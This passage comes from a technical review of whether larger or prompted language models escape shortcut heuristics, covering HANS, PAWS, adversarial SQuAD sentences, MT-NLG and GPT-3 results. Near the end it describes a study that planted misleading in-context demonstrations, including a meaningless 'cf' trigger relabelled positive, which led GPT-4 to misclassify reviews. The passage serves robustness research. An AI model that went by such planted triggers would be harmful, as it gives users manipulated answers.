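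CLIP's results are much weaker evidence that a prompted language model avoids shortcuts. CLIP chooses from a list of names and doesn't learn from demonstrations in a prompt. Its few-shot results came from fitting a classifier, so they provide no evidence about GPT-3's few-shot prompting. Recognizing a banana in a sketch is also a different problem from NLI, which often depends on word order.

Radford and colleagues wrote that they were curious whether the result would hold for the GPT family. They noted that a 2020 study of question answering by Miller and colleagues had found little evidence of improved effective robustness.

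The type of shortcut also matters. The web contains paintings, cartoons and toys of most animals, so training data drawn from it includes many polar bears away from snow. Image data cannot show whether the web also contains enough sentences that share their words but differ in meaning, like "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor".

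## Samuel Bowman argues that the failures belong to older, weaker models

Unlike CLIP's results, which came from images, most of the sceptics' evidence came from language. In October 2021 the NLP (natural language processing) researcher Samuel Bowman argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that much of that evidence was out of date. He complained that his colleagues kept citing the failures of old systems as if current ones shared them (Bowman, 2021). The paper appeared the next year at ACL, the field's main conference.

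Samuel Bowman, a professor at New York University, was qualifying evidence he had helped produce. He co-created SNLI and MultiNLI, and co-wrote the 2018 paper by Gururangan's team on the artifacts in both. In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2023), he recalled to Potts, his former adviser, that SNLI was full of children and dogs in parks. A model could memorize that "frisbee" and "dog" followed by "outdoors" meant entailment, and he said such heuristics "added up to working pretty well".

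Bowman thought highly capable AI might be catastrophic, and he told readers of a draft that he wanted to introduce NLP researchers to that concern, so he was not simply an advocate of scaling.

### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

Bowman used "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that make the best systems seem much less capable than they are. His main example was how people cited Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). Jia and Liang tested systems on SQuAD, in which a system answers a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl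 XXXIV", a leading system answered "Jeff Dean".

A program generated these sentences by changing names, numbers and other words in the question, inventing an answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. In the harsher test, AddSent, the researchers tried several sentences on each system and counted its worst answer. In AddOneSent, they picked one sentence at random. Across sixteen systems, AddSent cut the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 75 to 36.

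Bowman compared the 2017 system that had the best ordinary score with two pretrained models, using figures from *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020). The last column gives Jia and Liang's human scores.

| Test | ReasoNet Ensemble (2017) | BERT Base (2018) | XLNet Base (2019) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
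| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 | 80 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 | 89 |

Error rates had roughly halved in two years. Bowman concluded that nobody had reason to expect current systems to fail as often as the 2017 ones, or in the same way.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the progress because it starts from ReasoNet, which had the best score without the added sentences in 2017. Another system, Mnemonic Reader, did better with them, scoring 46.6 on AddSent and 56.0 on AddOneSent. XLNet's error was 42% lower than Mnemonic Reader's on AddSent and 48% lower on AddOneSent.

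A different worry comes from *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), which attributes one model's high scores on these sets largely to better reading in general, with little added robustness. Better general reading explains little of the gain in Bowman's table. The weakest and strongest of the sixteen systems were 31 points apart on ordinary questions but only 16 apart on AddSent. At that rate, XLNet's eight-point lead over ReasoNet on ordinary questions would correspond to a lead of about four points on AddSent, but the actual lead was 30.

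The table is good evidence that newer models were more robust, but it does little to show that size was the reason. BERT Base and XLNet Base are about the same size, so the gain between them must come mostly from differences in training method and data. Adding a single sentence still lowered XLNet's score by 12 points, compared with about 3 for people. The scores alone can't show whether XLNet's remaining mistakes had the same cause as ReasoNet's.

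### Old models in new papers

Bowman quoted a 2020 paper in which Tal Linzen, a co-creator of HANS, cited Jia and Liang for a claim about "current deep learning systems." But Jia and Liang had tested only systems that predate modern pretraining.

Bowman found that the lag was more often shorter and harder to notice. He took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, another large NLP conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. A similar count for a conference in late 2021 gave two years. A reader surveying the literature would therefore compare the successes of the newest models with the weaknesses of older ones.

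Bowman acknowledged that careful analysis takes time, but newer models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa were so similar to BERT in design that researchers could usually have run the same tests on them. The results might have been very different, since on the Winograd pronoun puzzles in SuperGLUE, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

This part of the argument shows that researchers had not tested the newer models, but not how those models would have done. DeBERTa's 96% is also a benchmark score, the kind of evidence sceptics had learned to distrust.

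Bowman made a similar complaint about citations of Bender and Koller. He found their argument convincing under some definitions of meaning, but it can't be used to predict how well a model performs a task done entirely in text. A 2020 paper by Utama's team nevertheless cited it to support the claim that fine-tuned models succeed by exploiting biased patterns.

He also warned against reading much into absolute scores on adversarially collected tests, whose writers look for questions that a particular model gets wrong. Researchers could build such a test against any model that makes mistakes, and similar models would do badly on it however capable they are.

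Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test's makers set out to trick it or a similar model.

### Hype, bias and motives

Bowman wrote that NLP models show serious biases about race and gender, that researchers had no reliable way to reduce them, and that there was "no reason to believe" larger scale would resolve them satisfactorily. He thought underclaiming made such harms harder to fight, because a company that sees its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings that it is unfair. He also thought people were unlikely to prepare for the risks of powerful future systems if experts kept telling them that current ones barely work.

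Bowman suggested that researchers underclaimed because they were trying to counter hype. When he shared a draft online, one reader accepted his criticisms of particular papers but doubted this explanation. The reader pointed out that academics understate earlier work even in fields with no hype, to make a new method look better or its problem more pressing. Others copy citations without checking them. One of the papers Bowman criticized had cited Jia and Liang to motivate its own new system. It would be odd to fight hype by saying that NLP systems can't do something and then presenting one that can.

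Another reader cited a paper on machine ethics whose abstract reported 91% for the paper's own model and 52%, about chance, for GPT-3. But the GPT-3 figure came from prompts without examples, and it rose to about 84% with a revised prompt and a few examples.

Bowman largely agreed. He replied that an earlier draft had discussed these motives, but that he had chosen a more charitable explanation to avoid losing the readers he was criticizing. He conceded that this explanation was a little too charitable. He added that the incentives apply less neatly to people who study existing models than to people who build new ones. The disagreement is about why the claims were wrong and does not affect his evidence that they were wrong.

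### What happened to HANS as models grew

Bowman's table covers only reading comprehension. The best-known evidence about heuristics came from HANS, a test designed so that relying on matching words gives the wrong answer half the time. Other researchers had already tested larger models on it.

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned models of many sizes on MultiNLI. These are their average scores, where 50% on HANS is chance:

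| Model | Weights | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11 million | 76.3% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29 million | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT Base | 110 million | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT Large | 340 million | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa Base | 125 million | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa Large | 355 million | 90.0% | 82.1% |

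The four smallest models differ almost tenfold in size, and none did much better than chance on HANS. Anyone extrapolating from their scores would have wrongly predicted that the next larger model would do no better.

However, the number of weights is a poor guide to a model's HANS score. RoBERTa Base matched BERT Large with about a third of the weights. ALBERT Base, which has only 11 million weights because it reuses the same ones in every layer, scored 69.2%, level with BERT Base, and the two also scored about the same on MultiNLI. Across all the models, ordinary score predicts HANS score better than size does. This fits Bowman's claim about weaker models better than a claim about small ones.

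The exact figures are uncertain. The same model, BERT Base, scored 69% with the team's own training code but 54% with a standard library, and earlier papers had reported scores from 50.0% to 62.5%. The team trained for up to four passes through the data and found that generalizing to HANS took longer training, although the extra passes barely changed the larger models' MultiNLI scores.

HANS scores also depend on the random seed used in training. Zhou and colleagues trained each model ten times, changing only the seed. After they adjusted for the size of the test sets, BERT Large's scores varied 18 times as much on HANS as on MultiNLI. They traced most of this variation to groups of very similar sentences, on which a model's answers change together. A difference of two or three points on HANS could therefore be noise, but the rise from chance accuracy to about 80% is far too large for that.

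### The role of rare counterexamples

The improvement could mean that larger models had learned what entailment is, or that they had learned more from the few training examples that contradict the heuristic. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested the second explanation in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. Besides HANS, they used PAWS, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. Its pairs share nearly all their words, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" For PAWS, they trained the models on pairs of questions from Quora.

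| Model | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT Large | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Base | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Size and extra pretraining helped on HANS and did almost nothing on PAWS, where every model did worse than a coin toss.

Tu and colleagues looked for training examples that contradicted the heuristics. In 727 of MultiNLI's training examples, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but the hypothesis does not follow. McCoy's team had counted 261, presumably because they matched the sentences differently. Tu's team then deleted non-entailed examples, starting with those whose two sentences shared the most words, and HANS scores fell steadily. Once 6.4% of the training data was gone, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models with no pretraining. RoBERTa Large stayed above chance slightly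 longer. Deleting the same number of random examples had no such effect.

Longer training helps because the rare examples take longer to learn. BERT Base stopped improving on ordinary MultiNLI examples after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. A researcher who stops training when the ordinary score levels off would miss the later improvement on HANS.

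The Quora data also contains 247 counterexamples, so their presence alone is not enough. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long as those in HANS and have more complex grammar. When the researchers trained models directly on examples like those in each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but on PAWS the models struggled to reach 90% even with all 12,000 examples.

Tu and colleagues concluded that models of the time "do not extrapolate to unseen patterns". That may be too strong, because in the experiments by Warstadt's team, RoBERTa Base sometimes followed a grammatical rule rather than a superficial one even when no training example favoured the grammatical rule. But the deletion experiment is convincing evidence for their conclusion on HANS. Better pretrained models needed fewer counterexamples, but mostly went back to matching words when there were none.

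The "small model" answer therefore holds only where the training data includes some exceptions to the shortcut. Test makers can add exceptions for shortcuts they know about, as McCoy's team did, but not for shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

### Models with up to 13 billion weights

By 2023, researchers could fine-tune much larger models. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) addressed Bowman's complaint that the field still relied on BERT Base. They fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion weights, and tested them on data that NLP papers had used to measure robustness.

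Some of the old problems had largely gone. On 14 combinations of training and test data from different sources, at least one model scored over 90% on data from the training source and lost no more than three points on the other source. Models that classify reviews as positive or negative also held up on test sets designed to fool them. On Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, the best scores rose from XLNet's 69 to 84.1 on AddSent and from its 77 to 85.0 on AddOneSent.

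The AddSent figures may not be directly comparable. Gupta and colleagues tested on 2,560 altered paragraphs drawn from 1,000 questions, and their two scores are so close that they probably averaged over all the added sentences instead of counting the worst. AddOneSent is the safer comparison, and on that test the best model still lost about nine points from its ordinary score of 93.8.

HANS gave a more divided result. The table puts their best score for each heuristic beside those of Tu's team:

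| Model | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (Tu and colleagues) | 75.8% | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| RoBERTa Base (Tu and colleagues) | 88.5% | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| Best of 19 models (Gupta and colleagues) | 98.9% | 71.2% | 70.3% |

Lexical overlap, the broadest heuristic, had almost stopped causing errors, but the two narrower ones still caused many. Tu's team had found that about 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI were to the lexical overlap heuristic, and had suggested that further progress would need training data that covered the other two. The same pattern remained three years later, in models a hundred times larger.

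The biggest model did not always score best. A DeBERTa model with 435 million weights scored highest on the constituent heuristic, and a T5 model with 3 billion scored highest on subsequence. On lexical overlap, the 11-billion-weight T5 scored 98.9%, but a DeBERTa with 184 million weights reached 98.5%.

These results are harder to interpret because the models with the best scores had trained on SNLI, while Tu's had trained on MultiNLI. Gupta and colleagues also trained every model for only three passes through the data. Earlier studies had found that HANS scores keep rising well after that, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

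On PAWS, the best score was 50.9%. The team also ran 53 simple tests of the skills needed to spot duplicate questions, such as understanding negation and tracking who did what to whom. All the models scored above 89% on the ordinary benchmark, but their overall accuracy on the simple tests was as low as 51%, and no model got above 60% on seven of them. The T5 models with 3 and 11 billion weights did better than smaller ones, but two newer models with 13 billion weights did not improve on them. On several tests, accuracy fell by 10 points from one size to the next. Gupta and colleagues concluded that scaling "helps but is not a holistic solution".

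Training on better data looked more promising. When they trained the 11-billion-weight T5 on WANLI, a newer, higher-quality NLI dataset, its accuracy held up on all three parts of HANS. The test was somewhat easier, though, because they compared each result with the model's ordinary score, which was only 78.3%.

These results are evidence against the idea that size alone removes shortcuts from fine-tuned models. The team acknowledged that the results do not cover models as large as GPT-3, and by Bowman's rule nobody should cite them as evidence about the much stronger systems that came later.

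### How errors can fall while the heuristic remains

A model may raise its HANS score by learning more exceptions while still relying on word matching, so a higher score doesn't establish that it has stopped matching words.

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of sentences with complete word overlap, and the hypothesis follows from the premise in 500 of them. A model predicts "entailment" unless it detects a pattern, such as a passive verb, that it has learned to treat as an exception. If it detects 20% of the 500 exceptions, it labels 600 pairs correctly. If it detects 80%, it labels 900 correctly. The error rate drops from 40% to 10%, but every remaining error is a false "entailment" produced by the same rule. Such a model would score 71.2%, the best result on the constituent heuristic, if it detected about 42% of the exceptions.

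One way to distinguish the two possibilities is to see what a model does when it is unsure. Bhargava and colleagues took the MultiNLI training examples on which BERT Base and RoBERTa Base had been least confident and garbled some of the words, for instance by inserting random letters. If the models had no fallback, the damage should have hurt all three labels about equally. Instead, accuracy rose on entailed pairs and fell on contradictions:

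| Damage to the words | BERT Base, entailment / contradiction | RoBERTa Base, entailment / contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Letters inserted | +18.2 / −28.9 | +11.9 / −8.4 |
| Letters substituted | +35.5 / −23.9 | +20.4 / −17.6 |
| Letters swapped | +23.8 / −15.5 | +18.1 / −13.9 |
| Letters deleted | +31.7 / −10.3 | +18.4 / −16.3 |

Both models leaned towards "entailment" when the text was garbled, even though garbling left fewer matching words. RoBERTa Base, which had done much better on HANS, gained less on entailed pairs but leaned the same way. Bhargava and colleagues suggested that a model that can't recognize anything subtler may rely on whatever overlap is left. But garbling may also have hidden the one word that made a pair contradictory, which would lower accuracy on contradictions even in a model that did not rely on overlap. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that the models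 still used the overlap heuristic, but doesn't prove it.

A model's average score can improve even as it relies more on a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues found this in the celebrity photographs and in Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. For Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed, pretrained network and trained classifiers of different sizes on its output, giving extra weight to the rare groups. A small classifier got 26.6% of its worst group wrong. Classifiers large enough to fit all the training data got at least 42.4% of theirs wrong, although their average error was lower.

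To check that the shortcut was responsible, they built artificial data with one real and one spurious feature. Large models did worse than small ones on the rare groups, but when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, a large model did best. Discarding most of the common examples also helped. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it. As in Tu's experiments, the results depended on how rare the counterexamples were.

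But *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* reports that larger pretrained networks did better on the same bird pictures. Sagawa's bird experiment enlarged only the classifier on top of the network, which gave it more room to memorize exceptions without making it better at recognizing birds. A larger pretrained network may recognize the birds more easily. The later study is the closer comparison for language models that grow by pretraining, and it favours Bowman's argument.

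A falling benchmark error does not necessarily mean that a model relies less on spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a form of linear regression, that relying less on a spurious feature can mean a higher error on data like the training set. The feature helps predict the answer in such data, so a model can improve there while still using it.

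Contrast sets test for shortcuts more directly. Each set contains a test question and slightly changed versions with different answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. A shortcut that ignores the changed words will fail on at least one. Gupta and colleagues gave contrast sets for ten datasets to Flan-T5, an 11-billion-weight model that had trained on most of those datasets. It scored much higher on the original questions than on complete sets. It did considerably better than models from 2020 on complete sets for four of the datasets, though its score was high only for film reviews. On two others, BoolQ and DROP, its score on the original questions improved without a matching gain on complete sets.

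## Nvidia and Microsoft test whether prompting avoids the heuristics

Until the end of 2021, researchers ran HANS mostly on fine-tuned models. Brown and colleagues had argued that prompting carries less risk of shortcuts, but they had not tested GPT-3 on HANS. In January 2022, Smith, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia and Microsoft ran HANS on a prompted model three times as large as GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* introduced the model, MT-NLG, which has 530 billion weights and was trained on 270 billion tokens (chunks of text) from books, news, code and web pages.

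Most of the paper is about engineering, since the model's training state alone takes up more than 10 terabytes of memory. But in one section, Smith and colleagues accept the GPT-3 paper's argument about narrow fine-tuning data and test how far prompting avoids the problem.

### Demonstrations from other templates

Smith and colleagues turned every pair of sentences in HANS into a true-or-false question and compared the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False". The demonstrations in the prompt came from HANS's training examples. HANS has 30 sentence templates, which they call subcases, and in the main experiment no demonstration came from the same subcase as the test item. Before a question about a passive sentence, for instance, the prompt might contain solved examples with adverbs or relative clauses but no passives.

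This rule matters because BERT's perfect score after training on all 30 templates could mean that it had learned the templates and not the grammar. Even with the rule, a prompted model has an advantage over one fine-tuned only on MultiNLI, because its demonstrations are HANS examples with HANS's two labels, which the fine-tuned model doesn't see before the test.

Nobody had published HANS scores for a prompted generative model, so the team ran GPT-2 for comparison. Guessing scores 50%.

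| Model | No demonstrations | One demonstration | Several demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) | 54.8% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| MT-NLG (530 billion weights) | 51.6% | 60.0% | 73.2% |

GPT-2 never did much better than chance, however many demonstrations it received. MT-NLG started at chance and improved a great deal.

### Correcting a bias towards one answer

Much of MT-NLG's failure to score above 51.6% came from the way a prompted model answers. Without demonstrations, it gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 70%, with the rest going to other words. Two demonstrations raised the combined probability to 100%. The model also strongly favored one of the two answers, regardless of the sentences it was given.

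This bias toward one answer can hide a real ability. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 80% when the hypothesis follows and 60% when it doesn't. It answers "True" every time and scores 50%, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. If the researcher moves the cut-off from 50% to 70%, the model scores 100%. Smith and colleagues shifted MT-NLG's cut-off in this way and put more demonstrations in the prompt, and accuracy rose to 78.6%.

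The labels of the demonstrations have a similar effect. The more non-entailment examples a prompt contained, the likelier the model was to answer "non-entailment", and the fewer it contained, the less likely. The order mattered too, and the model did best when the two labels were shuffled or alternated. (Prompted models are also sensitive to wording in general: *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that swapping in synonyms changed one large model's score on a general-knowledge test by 9.4 points.)

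The label effect raises doubt about the 73.2%. Smith and colleagues write that with two demonstrations, they raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73% by using only entailment examples. Their table gives 73.16% for "several demonstrations", without specifying how many. They don't say whether the two scores come from the same run, but they probably do, since they match to the nearest point. If so, their main result comes from a prompt in which both demonstrations had the same label, chosen because it offset the model's bias.

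Without the one-sided choice of examples, the score is 70.2%, still 20 points above chance, so the main result depends little on that choice. The choice added three points. Two entailment examples can't show a model how entailment differs from non-entailment, so this gain came from a better balance of answers, not from the model getting better at telling the two apart. The gain from moving the cut-off has the same explanation. Balancing the answers is also easier on HANS, where exactly half the pairs are entailed, than on questions whose mix of answers is unknown.

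### Which sentences the model got right

Smith and colleagues also report MT-NLG's accuracy on each of the 30 subcases, with 32 demonstrations and a correction for its lean. The 30 scores average 75.4%. Grouped by heuristic, they compare with McCoy's results for fine-tuned BERT as follows:

| Heuristic | BERT, hypothesis follows | BERT, does not follow | MT-NLG, hypothesis follows | MT-NLG, does not follow |
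|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% | 64% | 98% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% | 84% | 61% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% | 76% | 70% |

BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time, but MT-NLG did not. On lexical overlap, MT-NLG made the opposite error, rejecting more than a third of the hypotheses that do follow from the premise.

That pattern suggests a different shortcut. In the subsequence and constituent items, the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise, while in the lexical overlap items its words are spread out or reordered. A model that answered "entailment" for exact copies and "non-entailment" for reshuffled words would do well on the non-entailed lexical overlap items without parsing the sentences. Smith and colleagues similarly noted that the model is less affected by superficial similarity when the match is looser. They took the result as evidence that it relies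 at least partly on heuristics.

It can't be the whole explanation, because a rule about word order would confuse three subcases. "The senators mentioned the artist" does not imply that the artist mentioned the senators, and MT-NLG got 97.5% of such cases right. "The authors were supported by the tourist" does imply that the tourist supported the authors, although the nouns are again swapped, and the model got 74.6% of these right. When the nouns of a passive sentence kept their order in an active hypothesis, the hypothesis did not follow, and the model scored 94.7%. Fine-tuned BERT had scored 0% on that last group. No simple rule about word order gives all three results, so the model must have been using the passive construction itself.

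Some of MT-NLG's failures are ones that people share. It scored 26.2% on items such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which a reader may briefly take to mean that the managers heard the secretary. Its failures on conjunctions are strange. If the secretary and the lawyers called the president, then the secretary called the president, yet MT-NLG scored only 45.6% on lexical overlap items of this kind. This surprised Smith and colleagues, who warned that human intuition about which sentences are easy may be a poor guide to how language models perform.

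### Two conclusions

The paper's favourable conclusion is that very large models take grammar into account when prompted, without any fine-tuning, and do so better with more size and more pretraining. The evidence for pretraining is cleaner. The team tested copies of MT-NLG saved at different points in its training, and the later ones did better. The evidence for size comes from comparing GPT-2 with MT-NLG, which is about 350 times as large and was trained on different text. MT-NLG did much better, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size.

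They also conclude that in-context learning, meaning learning from the examples in a prompt, "cannot be seen as an automatic solution" to overfitting on narrow distributions. Their evidence is that accuracy rose substantially with more demonstrations when they dropped the rule about subcases, whereas under the rule most copies of the model did best with two demonstrations and got worse with more. Without the rule, the chance that at least one demonstration matches the test item's subcase rises from about 7% with two demonstrations drawn at random from 30 subcases to about 66% with 32. The model therefore gained most from examples of the same kind as the question, as a fine-tuned model does.

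The result supports a weaker claim than "overfitting" suggests. A model overfits its prompt if the demonstrations make it worse at other kinds of question than it would be with none. That happened only in part, since even mismatched examples helped at first. Smith and colleagues guessed that the later decline also came from extra examples distracting a weak model from the question. The fully trained MT-NLG kept improving with mismatched examples, which they took as a sign that scale and training reduce the problem. Their word "automatic" is accurate, because prompted MT-NLG showed much less of the bias that McCoy had found in BERT, but it reached its best scores only after the researchers had offset its lean toward one answer by choosing the demonstrations' labels or shifting the cut-off.

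Prompting also did not beat fine-tuning. RoBERTa Large, which has about 1/1,500 as many weights as Nvidia and Microsoft's model, had scored between 77% and 82% on HANS when Tu's and Bhargava's teams fine-tuned it on all of MultiNLI.

### Fine-tuning a model in prompt format

Smith and colleagues did not fine-tune MT-NLG, so their experiment does not show how fine-tuning would have affected it. Utama and colleagues had fine-tuned RoBERTa Large a few months earlier, and its HANS score fell to 54.8%.

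They kept the fill-in-the-blank prompt throughout the fine-tuning, so the result separates two things that "prompting" often means at once: the model answers by predicting a word, and its pretrained weights stay unchanged. The prompt format alone gave almost no protection against the heuristics. A RoBERTa fine-tuned in the ordinary way, with a new classifier on top, scored 52.6%, only about two points lower than the one fine-tuned with the prompt.

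Fine-tuning also lowered scores on challenge sets other than HANS. Fine-tuning on SNLI lowered the score on a set of scrambled sentences from 64.7 to 50.1. Fine-tuning on pairs of Quora questions lowered the score on PAWS, which tests near-identical questions with different meanings, from 51.8 to 29.6. Training for more or fewer passes through the data made little difference, so the researchers attributed the drops to the number of examples rather than the number of training steps.

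They considered this a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. If so, limiting changes to the weights should help. Penalizing these changes recovered part of the lost performance on all three challenge sets, raising the score on PAWS to 37.1 and on the scrambled sentences to 55.4. Freezing the lowest 18 of the network's 24 layers worked less well. It kept the HANS score at 61.6% but lowered the MultiNLI score by nearly eight points, and it did worse on the scrambled sentences than ordinary fine-tuning.

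### GPT-3 on the challenge sets

Later in 2022, Si, Gan and colleagues used a stronger prompted model to make the comparison that Brown and colleagues had left out. Their paper, *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, tested Code-Davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 also known as Codex. They gave it 16 random demonstrations from MultiNLI before the HANS questions and 16 from the Quora data before the PAWS questions, then compared it with models fine-tuned on those datasets.

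| Test | BERT Large, fine-tuned | RoBERTa Large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 86.2% | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| HANS | 71.4% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
| Quora questions | 91.3% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| PAWS | 40.1% | 39.5% | 73.7% |

Si and colleagues concluded that few-shot prompting is more robust than fine-tuning smaller models, because GPT-3 lost so little between the ordinary test and the challenge set. That reading is generous for HANS, where GPT-3 lost only 2.3 points against RoBERTa's 12.0, but started 11.5 points lower and finished slightly behind. The drops are also hard to interpret because MultiNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so a model that guessed at random would score 17 points higher on HANS.

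PAWS is much better evidence, because larger fine-tuned models had made almost no progress on it. The prompted GPT-3 scored 73.7%.

The improvement depended on a better model as well as a prompt, however. With the same number of demonstrations, an earlier GPT-3 of 175 billion weights, Text-Davinci-001, scored 42.4% on PAWS, about the same as fine-tuned BERT, and a version with 6.7 billion weights scored 32.1%. These earlier models were also worse at the ordinary Quora questions, scoring 72.4% and 40.1%. With four demonstrations instead of 16, Code-Davinci-002 scored five points lower on the Quora questions but seven points higher on PAWS. This is only one comparison, but it is what one would expect if extra examples from a narrow dataset led the model to learn shortcuts specific to that dataset.

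On HANS, GPT-3's accuracy depended on the heuristic:

| Heuristic | GPT-3, hypothesis follows | GPT-3, does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| Subsequence | 84.0% | 53.7% |
| Constituent | 87.2% | 42.2% |

GPT-3 had nearly overcome the broadest heuristic but still followed the two narrower ones about half the time. MT-NLG and the best fine-tuned models in Gupta's study also had more trouble with those two. Tu's team had attributed the difficulty to MultiNLI, which has few counterexamples to the narrower heuristics. That can't be the full explanation for GPT-3, which was given only 16 MultiNLI examples. Si and colleagues thought pretraining was the likely source, which would fit the exception Brown and colleagues had made for very broad correlations.

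On other tests, GPT-3 lost less accuracy than the fine-tuned models. Its accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.1% on the original test to 93.6% on the contrast set, while BERT's fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, GPT-3 fell by 5.5 points and RoBERTa by 15.0.

One result seems to contradict Smith and colleagues, who found that matching the examples to the question mattered a lot. On a collection of reading-comprehension datasets, GPT-3 averaged 77.2 on six unfamiliar sources whether its eight demonstrations came from those sources or from others. The difference may be due to the tasks. Reading-comprehension questions ask for the same kind of thing wherever the passage comes from, so a demonstration adds little. In HANS, the examples also have to show what counts as entailment, and an example with the same grammar as the test item comes close to giving the answer.

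### Demonstrations chosen to mislead

Random demonstrations from MultiNLI carry weak cues, but Si and colleagues deliberately made the cues strong. They used questions about people from different social groups, some answerable from the passage and some not. A handful of examples was enough to teach GPT-3 a shortcut as crude as any in MultiNLI. When all the demonstrations were unanswerable questions, with answers like "cannot be determined", it got 99.9% of the unanswerable questions right and 13.2% of the answerable ones. With a balanced prompt, it scored 96.8% and 76.0%.

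*DecodingTrust* applied the idea to HANS in 2023, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. Eight were HANS examples with one kind of sentence, such as the passive, and all had the same label. The other eight came from SNLI and had the opposite label. A model that trusted the pattern would then give every passive sentence the same answer. The researchers tested it on 2,000 sentences of that kind, half of them entailed, so that following the pattern would score 50%. These are some results for prompts that tied the pattern to non-entailment:

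| Kind of sentence | GPT-3.5, no demonstrations | GPT-3.5, misleading | GPT-4, no demonstrations | GPT-4, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clause on the subject or object | 91% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | 89% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Clause under a verb | 59% | 78% | 58% | 51% |

In three of the four rows, GPT-4 did not follow the pattern at all, and in two it did better than with no examples. The examples were still correct and showed what the task was.

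The last row is the exception. "The professors knew that the students ran" entails that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not entail that the tourists shouted. The difference depends on the meaning of the verb. GPT-4 already did badly on these sentences, mostly giving one answer. With the misleading prompt, it gave almost every sentence the same answer, while GPT-3.5 improved by 19 points. GPT-4 seems to have used the shortcut as a fallback, following the prompt's pattern only where it had no reliable method of its own. Garbled text similarly brought out the overlap heuristic in the fine-tuned models that Bhargava's team tested.

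A stronger model may learn the pattern more readily if nothing in the text competes with it. In another experiment, *DecodingTrust* took 16 negative film reviews, added the meaningless string "cf" to eight of them and changed the labels of those eight to positive. GPT-4 then called 89% of new reviews containing "cf" positive, against 30% for GPT-3.5, and still classified 95% of ordinary reviews correctly. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a similar effect, in which small models answer at random and larger ones follow a misleading pattern in the examples. However, a model that learns a rule from examples in a prompt is doing what its users want, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this rule is misleading.

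The same sensitivity can help the user. *DecodingTrust* also tested the models on four grammar tasks from the dataset that Warstadt's team had built to pit linguistic rules against superficial ones. On the hardest task, GPT-4 scored 54% with 16 random demonstrations. Adding one more demonstration, a near-copy of the test sentence with the opposite label, raised GPT-4's score to 87% and GPT-3.5's from 52% to 84%. Few users could supply such an example for every question.

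Learning from context doesn't inherently protect against spurious cues. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained small networks from scratch to classify birds using examples given in context, and found that the usual training method left the networks vulnerable to misleading backgrounds.

### Model size and written reasoning

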